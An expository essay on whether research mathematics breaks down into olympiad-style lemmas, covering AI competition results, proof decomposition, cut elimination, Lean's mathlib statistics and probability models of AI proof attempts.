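# Does research mathematics break down into competition-style problems?

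## What a competition problem is, and what the claim about research says

Research mathematicians look for new theorems and prove them, and a long proof requires proving smaller results along the way. AI systems can now solve the hardest problems in mathematical competitions. According to one argument, this skill lets them do much of the work of research, because most of those smaller results, along with the computations and the checking of cases, are problems of much the same kind. Critics answer that the hard part comes earlier, in finding the concepts that make a problem approachable and the right way to divide it. Whether the argument holds depends largely on what "the same kind" means, so this section begins by explaining what a competition problem is.

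### What a contestant gets

The best-known competition is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students that began in Romania in 1959 and now draws more than 600 contestants. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, and contestants may bring pens, rulers and compasses but no books or calculators. Participating countries submit the problems with solutions and keep to pre-university mathematics. A committee makes a shortlist, from which a jury of team leaders picks the six problems. The jury also settles the official wording and approves every translation. A contestant who still finds a statement unclear can send the jury a written question in the first half hour. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

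A contestant therefore knows a good deal before doing any mathematics. The problem is stated exactly, somebody has already solved it with school mathematics, and the jury thinks a gifted teenager can do the same in a morning. Contestants can also know roughly how hard each problem is meant to be. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?* lists the planned order from easiest to hardest as problems 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 and 6, so anyone stuck on problem 1 can be fairly sure they have missed something simple.

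A competition-style problem is short and self-contained, and its setters know that standard tools solve it within hours. The first problem of the 1959 olympiad was to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified for any whole number n. Three times the denominator minus twice the numerator is 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1, so any number that divides both must also divide 1, and the fraction cannot be simplified. Today's problems are far harder, but a contestant still doesn't have to wonder whether the statement is true or how anyone came up with it. In some problems the contestant must find the answer, such as all numbers with a certain property, but still knows that an answer exists and that it has a short proof.

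AI went from partial to full marks on this exam in two years. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems for 28 points, the silver-medal standard (Google DeepMind, 2025). People had to translate the problems into formal languages for them, and some solutions took up to three days (Simon Willison, 2025). In 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems for 35 points, the gold-medal standard, and DeepMind's worked from the ordinary wording within the contestants' time limit. The mathematician Emily Riehl objected in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025) that such models often generate several solutions and submit the one they rate best, which students may not do. In July 2026, Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*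 that a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) had scored 42 out of 42. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026), Huawei also announced a perfect score, and only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. An investor, Deedy Das, then gave the same six problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported full marks for all four.

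### What a researcher may lack

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has won both an IMO gold medal and the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. He drew this contrast for students well before the discussion involved AI. In *On requests for career advice*, a page he has since replaced, he tells them not to expect the "cut-and-dried, neat flavour" of an olympiad problem in later study. He grants that someone with olympiad training might finish individual steps quickly, but says most of a solution is likely to need slower work, such as reading the literature, applying known techniques, trying special cases and looking for counterexamples.

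A researcher may not even have the right statement to prove. Tao remarks that the exact form of a lemma, an intermediate statement that one proves on the way to a theorem, is often unclear until one has proved it. So one keeps asking whether a weaker version would do, or whether one could drop an awkward hypothesis. The statement may also be false. Tao advises trying to refute an ambitious claim first, because one either finds a counterexample, which saves a lot of time, or runs into an obstruction that hints at what a proof would have to overcome. A contestant would waste time trying to refute a problem that begins "prove that", because the statement is already known to be true.

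Research problems can also require techniques that competition problems don't. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind turned its olympiad model into Aletheia, a research agent (an AI model that works through many steps with tools). According to the paper, olympiad solutions usually fill a few pages and use theorems from the school curriculum, whereas research papers often run to dozens of pages and draw on techniques from a vast literature. People face the same barrier, and Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, who came to Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there." Sometimes the whole field lacks what a problem needs, and Tao then advises setting the problem aside and returning in a couple of years. Even when a problem can be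 solved, he considers months of work normal. Riehl contrasts the nine hours of an olympiad with nine years at the frontier.

A case from Feng and colleagues suggests how much it helps a contestant just to know that a problem can be solved in the time allowed. The team ran Aletheia on 700 problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. One of them, from 1980, turned out to be nearly identical to a problem on the 2012 selection test for China's IMO team. The mathematics hardly differed, but the teenagers who took the test had the advantage of knowing that a solution was within reach.

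People often say that olympiads differ from research. In *against the research vs olympiads mantra*, the olympiad coach Evan Chen (2016) agreed but wished people would stop saying it. The comparison doesn't fully answer the argument about AI, because it is between whole research problems and whole competition problems, while the argument is about the parts of research problems. Tao concedes in his warning that olympiad training helps people solve some of these parts quickly. People who expect AI to go far in research build on that concession and dispute his estimate that most of the work is the slower kind.

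### Lemmas, plans and proof checkers

A decomposition of a theorem is a division into lemmas that together imply it. For example, Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers follows from two lemmas. The first is that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor. The second is that multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that no prime on the list divides. That number therefore has a prime divisor missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

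A plan is a decomposition that someone has proposed before anyone knows whether its lemmas are true and provable. Suppose a student notices that 2 + 1 = 3, 2·3 + 1 = 7 and 2·3·5 + 1 = 31 are all prime, and so are the next two numbers of this form, 211 and 2,311. The student plans to prove that every number of this form is prime. Euclid's theorem would follow, since each number would be a new and larger prime. But the next one is 2·3·5·7·11·13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509, so the lemma is false, even though the reasoning from lemma to theorem was sound.

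A framework is the body of concepts, definitions and theory that people use to state a problem and find a plan for solving it. For Euclid's theorem, it is little more than the idea of divisibility. A framework can also draw on mathematics that seems far removed from the problem. Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers, but Tao observed in Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’* (2024) that much of the mathematics developed to prove it is not necessarily about whole numbers.

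Proof checkers are programs that verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, one exact enough for a computer to follow. Rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language is called formalization. Lean is the formal language and checker that mathematicians use most, and its library, mathlib, contains much of the undergraduate curriculum, so nobody has to begin from the axioms. When Tao used Lean to formalize his recent proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets of numbers with few distinct sums, he and his collaborators broke the proof into many small steps, and more than 20 people each supplied some of them. He did not need to read their contributions line by line, because Lean had checked them. The same arrangement works when the contributor is an AI model, and a wrong proof of a step then wastes little more than the time it took to generate.

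### Four claims that travel together

In that 2024 interview Tao predicted that within three years AI would be a great "co-pilot" for mathematicians. He imagined a mathematician working on a theorem where "there's one step that you think is true, but you can't quite see how." The mathematician asks the AI to prove that step, and it may succeed. This is an early and modest form of the argument, in which the human has already broken down the proof, has good reason to believe the missing lemma, and uses the AI to fill one gap.

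The stronger argument, that skill at competitions carries AI through most of research, needs four separate claims:

1. Every finished proof divides into short steps.
2. Those steps are competition-style problems, in kind and in difficulty.
3. People or machines can find the division at reasonable cost.
4. Proofs of this sort make up most of research work.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the next. When people argue about whether research "breaks down" into olympiad problems, one side often defends the claim about finished proofs while the other attacks the claim about finding the division, and both may be right.

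Finished proofs divide into short steps as a matter of logic, and formalization projects confirm this daily, since Lean accepts only proofs in that form. This alone is weak evidence that research breaks down into competition-style problems, because inspired and dull proofs both divide into the same small steps. In Tao's project, the proof also existed before anyone divided it into steps. He described finding the human proof first as the fastest way to a formal one.

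The natural way to test whether the steps are of competition difficulty is to give AI models pieces of real research. Feng and colleagues offer a partial answer from early 2026. The AI agent Aletheia scored 93 percent on a set of 30 olympiad-style problems. On doctoral-level exercises it offered solutions to fewer than 60 percent, and a little over 82 percent of those solutions were correct, so it solved about half the exercises. Like olympiad problems, exercises have a clear statement and a known solution, so the drop seems to come more from the specialized knowledge they require than from the lack of assurance that a solution exists. Most of the long-open Erdős problems that the agent solved turned out to be quite elementary, which shows that some open questions are of competition difficulty. But the agent resolved only four open questions out of 700, and those were naturally among the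 easier ones, so the result doesn't show that most are. Questions from mathematicians' own unpublished work provide a more direct test. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, June 2026) reports that the best model solved six of ten such questions in the second round of a challenge called First Proof. Models have improved a good deal since then.

The two camps differ most over how much effort it takes to find the division. Dividing a theorem is trivial if the pieces don't matter, because for any statement A, "A" and "A implies the theorem" make a valid decomposition. Tao complained in 2024 that people who break up a problem often end up with harder problems, and that AI had shown no sign of doing better. How much effort is reasonable also depends on who is doing the work. A mathematician who follows a bad plan may lose a year, while a machine that can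 try a thousand plans in parallel can still succeed when nearly all of them fail, as long as it can tell which ones did. The relevant evidence includes AI provers that set their own subgoals (lemmas on the way to a larger theorem), the odds that a long chain of steps contains no error, and above all the famous open problems that AI solved in 2026, where one can ask who found the plan and who found the steps.

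It is not always clear whether a person or an AI supplied the idea for a proof. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and two colleagues wanted to prove a general statement about the ways a sphere can sit inside certain geometric spaces. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), they first gave an AI system a simpler case. Its proof revealed a structure they had not seen, which they used to work out how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument, and the AI filled in the details. The AI's role in this last stage matches Tao's co-pilot almost exactly. But the sketch drew a good deal on the AI's earlier proof, and Vakil himself asked whose idea it was.

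Even if a machine could find every plan and prove every lemma, we would still not know how much of research consists of proving given statements. Mathematicians also choose problems, frame definitions and make conjectures, and their own accounts of where AI has saved them time are the best evidence on the proportions. In a talk that OpenAI (2026) summarized in March, Tao expected that as routine problem-solving gets easier, the scarce skills will become choosing the right problem, designing the workflow and checking the result. But AI can do more than routine problem-solving. Quanta Magazine describes five mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to search for large values of a certain quantity attached to pairs of permutations. When they studied the program it had produced, they found that the permutations formed enormous higher-dimensional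 cubes, a structure that had gone unnoticed for 50 years. No one had set finding this structure as a problem, and it took the mathematicians to recognize what the program had found.

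## How a finished proof divides into lemmas

A finished proof forms a dependency graph, in which each statement is a node with arrows to the statements its proof uses. For Euclid's theorem on primes, arrows run from the theorem to its two lemmas, and from those to basic facts about division. The arrows never form a loop, because the proof of any statement in a loop would depend on the statement itself. Following the arrows therefore leads eventually to definitions and axioms.

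Lean works at the bottom of this graph. Its kernel, the small program that does the final checking, accepts only elementary inferences, such as concluding B from A and "A implies B". A deep theorem needs more of these inferences than a school exercise, but they are of the same kind, so the first of the four claims is weak evidence on its own.

If we cut a hundred-page proof into single inferences, every piece is trivial, but nobody could have listed the pieces without already having the proof. If we leave it whole, the only piece is as hard as the theorem. The argument about AI needs a division in between, with pieces small enough for a contestant to prove and natural enough for someone to think of before having the proof.

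### One theorem, divided in two ways

In 1640 Pierre de Fermat stated that every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. For example, 5 = 4 + 1, 13 = 9 + 4 and 29 = 25 + 4. The proofs below use congruences, where a ≡ b (mod p) means that p divides a − b.

Aigner and Ziegler (2014), in *Representing numbers as sums of two squares*, give a proof based on an idea of the Norwegian mathematician Axel Thue. It needs two lemmas:

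- *Square root of −1.* Some whole number s satisfies s² ≡ −1 (mod p). For p = 13 we can take s = 5, because 25 = 2·13 − 1.
- *Small solutions.* For every s there are whole numbers x and y, not both zero and both smaller than √p in size, such that x ≡ sy (mod p).

Squaring the congruence joins the lemmas. This gives x² ≡ s²y² ≡ −y², so p divides x² + y². Each square is less than p, so the sum lies strictly between 0 and 2p. The only multiple of p in that range is p, so x² + y² = p.

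We can find a square root of −1 by sorting the numbers from 1 to p − 1 into groups. Each group contains a number, its negative, its inverse (the number that multiplies with it to leave remainder 1 on division by p) and the negative of its inverse. For p = 13 the groups are {2, 11, 7, 6}, {3, 10, 9, 4}, {1, 12} and {5, 8}. Every group has either four members or two, and {1, p − 1} always has two. Since p − 1 is a multiple of 4, there is another group of two. In that group each number's inverse is also its negative, so the number's square is −1.

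The lemma on small solutions follows from the pigeonhole principle: if there are more letters than pigeonholes, two letters share a hole. For p = 13, there are 16 pairs (x′, y′) of whole numbers from 0 to 3, but x′ − 5y′ can leave only 13 different remainders when divided by 13, so two pairs must leave the same one. The pairs (0, 2) and (3, 0) both leave remainder 3. Subtracting the second from the first gives x = −3 and y = 2, which satisfy −3 ≡ 5·2 (mod 13), and their squares, 9 and 4, add up to 13.

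Another proof uses a new kind of number. The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Gauss introduced them in 1832, as Conrad notes in *The Gaussian Integers*. The size of a Gaussian integer is its norm, a² + b², so a sum of two squares is now the norm of a single number. Conrad proves three facts about these numbers:

- The norm of a product is the product of the norms.
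- One can divide with a remainder whose norm is smaller than the divisor's.
- Consequently, Gaussian integers factor into primes in essentially one way, and a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors.

With the same s as before, the prime p divides s² + 1, which factors as (s + i)(s − i). But p divides neither factor, because (s ± i)/p is not a Gaussian integer. So p is not prime among the Gaussian integers, and we can write it as a product of two Gaussian integers whose norms exceed 1. These norms multiply to p², so each equals p, and p is a sum of two squares. For p = 13 and s = 5, s² + 1 = 26 = (5 + i)(5 − i), and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) = 3² + 2².

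In *Sum of Two Squares*, Lynn writes this argument in a few lines and then asks why the last of Conrad's facts should hold. The question matters because the same plan fails with √−5 in place of i. Since 3 divides 1² + 5·1² = 6, the plan would show that 3 has the form a² + 5b², which is false. The plan fails because numbers of the form a + b√−5 do not always factor in only one way, as 6 is both 2·3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Anyone who proposed the plan for i before proving unique factorization took a real risk that it would fail.

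A strong contestant could handle each piece of both proofs, but would be much less likely to come up with some of them. The table gives a rough judgment.

| Piece | Could a contestant prove it when given it? | Could a contestant have proposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| A square root of −1 exists | Yes | Yes: if x² + y² ≡ 0, dividing by y² leads straight to it |
| Small solutions of x ≡ sy | Yes, with the pigeonhole principle | Perhaps, after seeing a similar trick |
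| Norms multiply | Yes, in a line of algebra | Only after deciding to use a + bi |
| Division with a smaller remainder | Yes, by rounding to the nearest Gaussian integer | Only after deciding to copy ordinary arithmetic |
| The Gaussian integers themselves | Nothing to prove, since they are a definition | Very unlikely without having met them |

Leonhard Euler first proved Fermat's statement in 1749, after much effort and by a longer route. Thue's lemma dates from 1902, more than 250 years after Fermat's statement, although a teenager who is good at mathematics can follow its proof in minutes. The delay is weak evidence that the lemma was hard to find, because nobody urgently needed another proof after Euler's. But it does show that a division into easy pieces can go unwritten for centuries. A contestant today may well know Thue's trick from a training book, so what a contestant can propose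 depends a good deal on what earlier mathematicians discovered.

The Gaussian integers take several pages to set up, which seems long for this one theorem, but they also give a fast way to find the two squares. Aigner and Ziegler point out that the pigeonhole proof doesn't help in practice with a ten-digit prime. With Gaussian integers, once we know s, we can run Euclid's algorithm for common divisors on p and s + i. For 13 and 5 + i, one division leaves the remainder 3 − 2i, which divides 5 + i exactly, and this gives 13 = 3² + 2².

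The choice of intermediate results can matter even when the overall method stays the same. *Thue's lemma in Z[i] and Lagrange's four-square theorem* (Pollack, 2018) revises a proof that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares. The original proof, published by G.J.O. Jameson in 2010, carries Thue's lemma over to the Gaussian integers. It shows that m, 2m or 3m is a sum of four squares, for any m not divisible by a square above 1. Removing the 3 takes an identity that rewrites three times a sum of four squares as another sum of four squares. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out, but Pollack says it "cannot be considered obvious to mathematical mortals". Pollack's version works modulo (1 + i)m and arrives at 2m or 4m. Factors of 2 are easy to remove, so the proof doesn't need the identity.

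### Proofs without lemmas

In 1935 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen gave the use of a lemma an exact form. Write Γ ⊢ A when A follows from the assumptions Γ. Gentzen's cut rule is:

From Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ C, conclude Γ, Δ ⊢ C.

Here A is the lemma. One part of the proof establishes A, another uses it to derive C, and A does not appear in the conclusion. Gentzen proved that in the standard systems of logic, one can turn any proof with cuts into a proof of the same statement without them.

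Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, goes through the argument. Suppose the lemma is "B implies D". Its proof shows how to get D from B, and where the main proof applies the lemma, it supplies B and then uses D. So one can replace the cut on "B implies D" with a cut on B and a cut on D, which are both simpler statements. If a cut is not yet in a position for this, one first moves it up the proof. Repeating these steps eventually removes every cut. In effect, the procedure repeats the lemma's proof wherever the original proof used the lemma.

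A cut-free proof contains only parts of the statement it proves, apart from particular values that replace variables. A program can therefore search for a proof mechanically, by starting from the theorem and repeatedly taking it apart, without inventing an intermediate statement. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), the main methods behind traditional automated provers work this way. The cut rule is much harder to use in a search because someone working backwards from the conclusion has to supply the intermediate statement A, which could be any statement.

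So there is always a proof that requires no inventive lemmas. It may just be too long to write down.

### How much a lemma can save

Suppose we can stand on rung 0 of a very tall ladder, and from any rung we can climb to the next. Proving that we can reach rung 1,024 takes 1,024 steps without lemmas. But we can first prove a lemma that we can climb two rungs from anywhere. Using that lemma twice proves a new lemma for four rungs, and using the new one twice gives eight. Ten lemmas get us to rung 1,024, and twenty get us past a million.

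*Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) proves that, for a family of statements like this one, every proof of the nth statement without lemmas (a "cut-free" proof) has more than 2^n steps, while the length of a proof with suitable lemmas grows only in proportion to n. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds those lemmas, but it needs the long proof as input.

Better lemmas shorten the proof far more. We call a number n strong if we can climb 2^n rungs from anywhere. Zero is strong because we can always climb one rung. If n is strong, so is n + 1, because we can make the same climb twice. The strong numbers therefore form another ladder, and we can repeat the doubling trick on it. With k lemmas about this new ladder, we show that 2^k is strong, so we can climb 2^(2^k) rungs of the original ladder. We can then define another ladder on top of this one, and each new ladder takes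 only a few more lines.

In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently proved that no rewriting can avoid this sort of growth. *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* (Moser and Zach, 2006) presents Orevkov's version, which uses a sequence of statements. The length of the kth statement's proof grows only in proportion to k if lemmas are allowed, but without them it grows roughly like a tower of k twos, each the exponent of the one below. The first four towers are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth is a number with 19,729 digits. This is much faster than exponential growth, since a tower eventually overtakes any fixed stack of exponentials.

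The American logician George Boolos looked for single examples that would make the point vivid. In *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984) Boolos gave an inference with a proof of a few pages that uses a handful of lemmas. As Aryal recounts, a cut-free proof of it would not fit in the physical universe. *A Curious Inference* (1987) goes further, and it is the ladder again with a very distant rung. The assumptions are that the number 1 has some property D and that whenever x has D, so does x + 1. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D, where f is the function with these rules:

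- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The function starts innocently, since f(1, x) is just 2x and f(2, x) is 2^x. Then f(3, x) is a tower of x twos.

| n | f(n, 3) | f(n, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |
| 5 | a tower of 65,536 twos | f(4, f(5, 3)) |

The number f(5, 5) is larger again, and a cut-free proof (one without lemmas) in first-order logic needs about that many steps. First-order logic allows statements about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers. Lemmas within first-order logic would not shorten the proof enough to make it feasible. Removing lemmas lengthens a proof by at most an exponential tower whose height depends on the proof's length, and f(5, 5) exceeds any tower of feasible height.

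Yet there is a short proof if we may talk about properties. Call a property inductive if 1 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does. Call a number reachable if it has every inductive property. We want to show that f(n, x) is reachable whenever n and x are. For n = 1 this is clear, because each step only adds 2. If it holds for n, the last rule for f shows that it holds for n + 1, one value of x at a time. So f(5, 5) is reachable. Since D is an inductive property, this proves that f(5, 5) has D without calculating f(5, 5).

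Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave this example to automated provers that can reason about properties. Once people had supplied suitable shorthand definitions, the provers found the lemmas of a short proof by themselves. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* reports that the definition of "inductive" is enough, and that the provers then finish in milliseconds. But people knew which concept to supply because Boolos had already published the proof. These were also traditional provers rather than language models, which can suggest definitions as well.

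The theorems of Statman and Orevkov show that without lemmas, a proof can be impossible to write out even when a short proof with lemmas exists. They do not show how hard it is to find the lemmas. Someone who knows the doubling trick can write down the whole sequence at once, but nothing in the original question suggests strong numbers to someone who doesn't. A short proof could be obvious or could take a century to discover.

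### What lemmas do in Lean's library

Logicians built these examples to be extreme. To see what lemmas save in ordinary mathematics, researchers have begun to measure mathlib, Lean's main library. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), Li, Peng and colleagues extracted the library's dependency graph as of February 2026. It has 308,129 entries (definitions, theorems and other named items) and 8.4 million dependencies between them, or about 27 per entry. A later collection, *TheoremGraph* (2026), covers 388,105 entries from 25 Lean libraries, about nine-tenths of them from mathlib.

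This graph differs from the one a mathematician would draw, so counting its arrows is a poor way to find the ideas that made a proof possible. Li and colleagues found that Lean inserts 74.2 percent of the arrows automatically, for instance to record what "+" means for the numbers in question. The second most used entry, with 69,580 uses, is the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a standard tool of number theory, is not in the top 100. In a small example about lists, the human plan had four nodes and Lean's graph of the same lemmas had seven.

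*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) compared each entry's written length with its length when every name is replaced by what it stands for, until only basic terms remain. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of dependency, and there are up to about 300 layers. One entry in algebraic geometry would expand to about 10^104 basic terms. The written length hardly changes, with a median of roughly 50 to 120 tokens (words and symbols) at almost every depth.

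That is much better evidence for the first claim than the fact that proofs reduce to inferences. People who organize mathematics for Lean manage to divide it into short pieces, in advanced subjects as well as elementary ones. But a short piece may have been hard to find. One entry expands to 10^48 terms but takes only seven tokens to write, because earlier entries contain nearly all of its content. Some fields may also divide less neatly than others. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that a self-contained stock of reusable lemmas is harder to build in analysis than in algebra.

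Aryal looked for intermediate claims inside individual proofs. Among about 143,000 mathlib proofs with at least ten steps, only 17 percent contain such a claim, and 74 percent of those claims are used only once. A claim used only once does not shorten the proof. For example, a proof that a ≤ c + 1 when a ≤ b and b ≤ c could first state that a ≤ c, but it is slightly shorter to put the reason for a ≤ c directly where the proof needs it. A few proofs with hundreds of nested claims would become 2^300 to 2^450 times longer without them, but such proofs are rare. Even the best possible reuse of repeated parts could halve the length of only about 2 percent of mathlib's proofs.

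Aryal's small savings are compatible with the huge ones that Aksenov and colleagues found, because Aryal removed only the claims inside each proof, while Aksenov and colleagues also expanded the definitions and theorems that the whole library shares. The comparison suggests that most of the saving comes from these shared definitions and theorems rather than from lemmas invented for a single theorem. This supports people who stress the importance of frameworks. It also helps AI, because a model working in Lean can use the same library as everyone else.

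Aryal also measured how efficiently AI divides its own proofs, using 96 projects from a library of mathematics that OpenAI's models wrote. About 40 percent of these proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent in mathlib. The AI proofs also achieve 31 percent of the saving available from stating repeated arguments once and reusing them, compared with 73 percent in mathlib. Some of this gap comes from automated commands that write routine steps into a proof. In proofs without such commands, the figures are 55 and 86 percent. Research projects by people reach 82 percent even though they are less polished than mathlib, so the gap doesn't seem to come only from mathlib's contributors reviewing and tidying their proofs.

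So the models produce valid divisions, but these save less space than people's do. That doesn't mean the models plan badly, since a claim that saves no space may still have helped a model find the proof. The measure is also limited, as Aryal acknowledges, because it counts two arguments as repeated only when they are identical, whereas a mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that applies to different cases. The lemma that we can climb two rungs from anywhere is general in this way, so the measure would miss the space it saves when we apply it at different rungs.

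## When a chain of steps succeeds and when it fails

If someone proves every lemma in a valid decomposition, the theorem follows. But an AI may fail to prove some of them. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) points out that a search with a limited budget may almost never find a proof, even when one exists.

### Multiplying the chances

An AI that rarely makes a mistake on a single step can still get most long proofs wrong. Suppose a proof has n steps and the AI gets each one right with probability p. If errors at different steps are independent, the whole proof is right with probability p^n. For p = 0.95, this is about 0.21 for 30 steps and about 0.006 for 100 steps.

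With a proof checker, the AI can find out which steps are wrong and try those again. Suppose it has k tries at each lemma, and assume that these are independent too. It fails at a lemma only if all k tries fail, so the chance of proving all n lemmas is

(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n.

If an AI has a p = 0.5 chance of proving a lemma on each try, and gets k = 10 tries at each of n = 30 lemmas, it completes the proof with probability about 0.97, even though it is much worse at single steps than the first AI. The length of the proof now hardly matters, because each extra try halves the chance of failing at a lemma, so a proof twice as long needs only one more try per lemma for the same odds.

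Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how, in August 2026, a team of AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. Without a checker, an AI would need an error rate of about one in 43,000 to have an even chance of getting them all right. With a checker, and a probability p = 0.5 of success on each try, twenty independent tries per theorem would give a 97 percent chance of proving them all. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. They had a great advantage because they were following a published proof and did not have to find the overall plan. Even so, their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a dependency graph of all the statements.

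The assumption that steps fail independently seems too optimistic for unchecked work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested language models on long runs of trivial steps, such as looking up numbers and keeping a running total. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy per step fell as the run went on, and earlier mistakes caused later ones, in large models as well as small ones. Letting the models reason before they answered stopped earlier mistakes from causing later ones. A proof checker should help too, because it keeps the AI from building on wrong lemmas.

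AI seems to find longer proofs harder, though much of the evidence comes from small or older models. *RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) tested five models on 613 theorems from six research projects in Lean, and success fell as a project's average proof length rose. The best result was 32.1 percent in the project with the shortest proofs (8.8 lines on average) and 2.7 percent in the one with the longest (27 lines). A model with a constant 88 percent chance of getting each line right would score close to both figures. But the models had 128 tries at each theorem, and the projects also differ in subject and style, so the fit may well be luck.

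*Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) tried six models on 100 theorems in Coq, another formal language. The models proved none of the 23 theorems with the longest human proofs, though the paper notes that length is only an indirect measure of difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested stronger models. Success again depended strongly on the size of the problem, but for GPT-5.2 and several other strong models, correct proofs were longer on average than the model's proofs overall, so a long proof does not fail just because it is long.

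### How lemmas shrink a search

Marvin Minsky made an early case for intermediate goals in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He imagined searching for a 20-step proof with 10 choices at each step, which gives 10^20 possible paths. Four lemmas along the way divide the proof into five stretches of four steps, each with 10^4 paths. Someone who knows the lemmas can search each stretch separately, so the path counts add instead of multiplying, and the total is only 5 × 10^4.

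Minsky concluded that finding such lemmas is worth a "relatively enormous effort". Even after a million failures, there would still be a gain of "perhaps" 10^10. (If each failure costs a full search of 5 × 10^4 paths, the gain is 2 × 10^9, which hardly weakens the point.)

The calculation assumes that the lemmas are evenly spaced. If all four fall within the first four steps, the last stretch still has 16 steps and 10^16 paths. Minsky also compared planning with blind search, but a language model can to some extent pick out promising steps. If it can narrow ten choices to two at each step, there are about a million paths without lemmas and 80 with them. Good lemmas still shorten the search greatly, but trying a million failed plans would now take longer than searching without a plan. The better an AI is at choosing steps, the fewer failed plans it takes to make planning slower than searching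 without a plan.

Experiments suggest that lemmas help. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. When the model had to write each Lean proof in one go, it solved none of the problems in 128 tries at each. When it could propose lemmas, get feedback from Lean and backtrack when a plan failed, it solved all 12. Because the second setup added feedback and backtracking as well as lemmas, the comparison doesn't show how much the lemmas alone helped.

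Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremBench*, come closer to isolating the effect of the lemmas. They gave small provers classical theorems, with and without the supporting lemmas from existing Lean proofs. Adding the lemmas raised the best prover's success rate on the main theorems within 64 tries from 5.3 to 26.3 percent, but the weakest prover gained nothing. A good plan helped the best prover a lot, though that prover still failed to prove about three-quarters of the theorems.

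### One hard lemma

Now suppose that 29 of the 30 lemmas have p = 0.5 and the last has p = 0.0001. On average a lemma takes 1/p tries, so the 29 easy ones take 58 tries in total and the hard one takes 10,000. With ten tries at each lemma, the chance of finishing the proof falls from 0.97 to about 0.001. An AI that has proved the 29 easy lemmas has done less than 1 percent of the expected work.

Even if 97 percent of lemmas are competition-style problems, the other 3 percent can take up nearly all the effort. This is a serious problem for the argument that AI can do most of the work of research because most lemmas are easy.

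Sometimes one can divide the hard lemma further. If it splits into two lemmas with p = 0.01 each, the expected number of tries drops from 10,000 to 200. This is Minsky's argument on a smaller scale, and it too depends on finding the right division.

It is also difficult to predict which lemma will be hard. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a log of the agents' estimates. They expected one step to take weeks, but an agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because a proof it had written earlier already contained the hard part. They expected another lemma to take days, but an agent then found that it needed one of the deepest theorems in the proof, which the project expected to take months.

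### When retries fail together

The formula for retries assumes that every lemma has the same p. Suppose instead that p varies between lemmas but still averages 0.5. The table gives the chance of proving 30 lemmas if their difficulties are independent.

| Chance of proving a lemma in one try | 1 try each | 10 tries each | 1,000 tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every lemma | 1 in a billion | 0.97 | Almost 1 |
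| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 1 in a billion | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Half the lemmas certain, half impossible | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

An average success rate for single tries is therefore a poor guide to what retries can achieve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of variation in data from small language models on 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every try failed fell exponentially with the number of tries. The average over all the problems fell much more slowly, because on a small fraction of them a single try almost never succeeded. It followed a power law, as in the middle row of the table, where doubling the tries roughly halves the failures.

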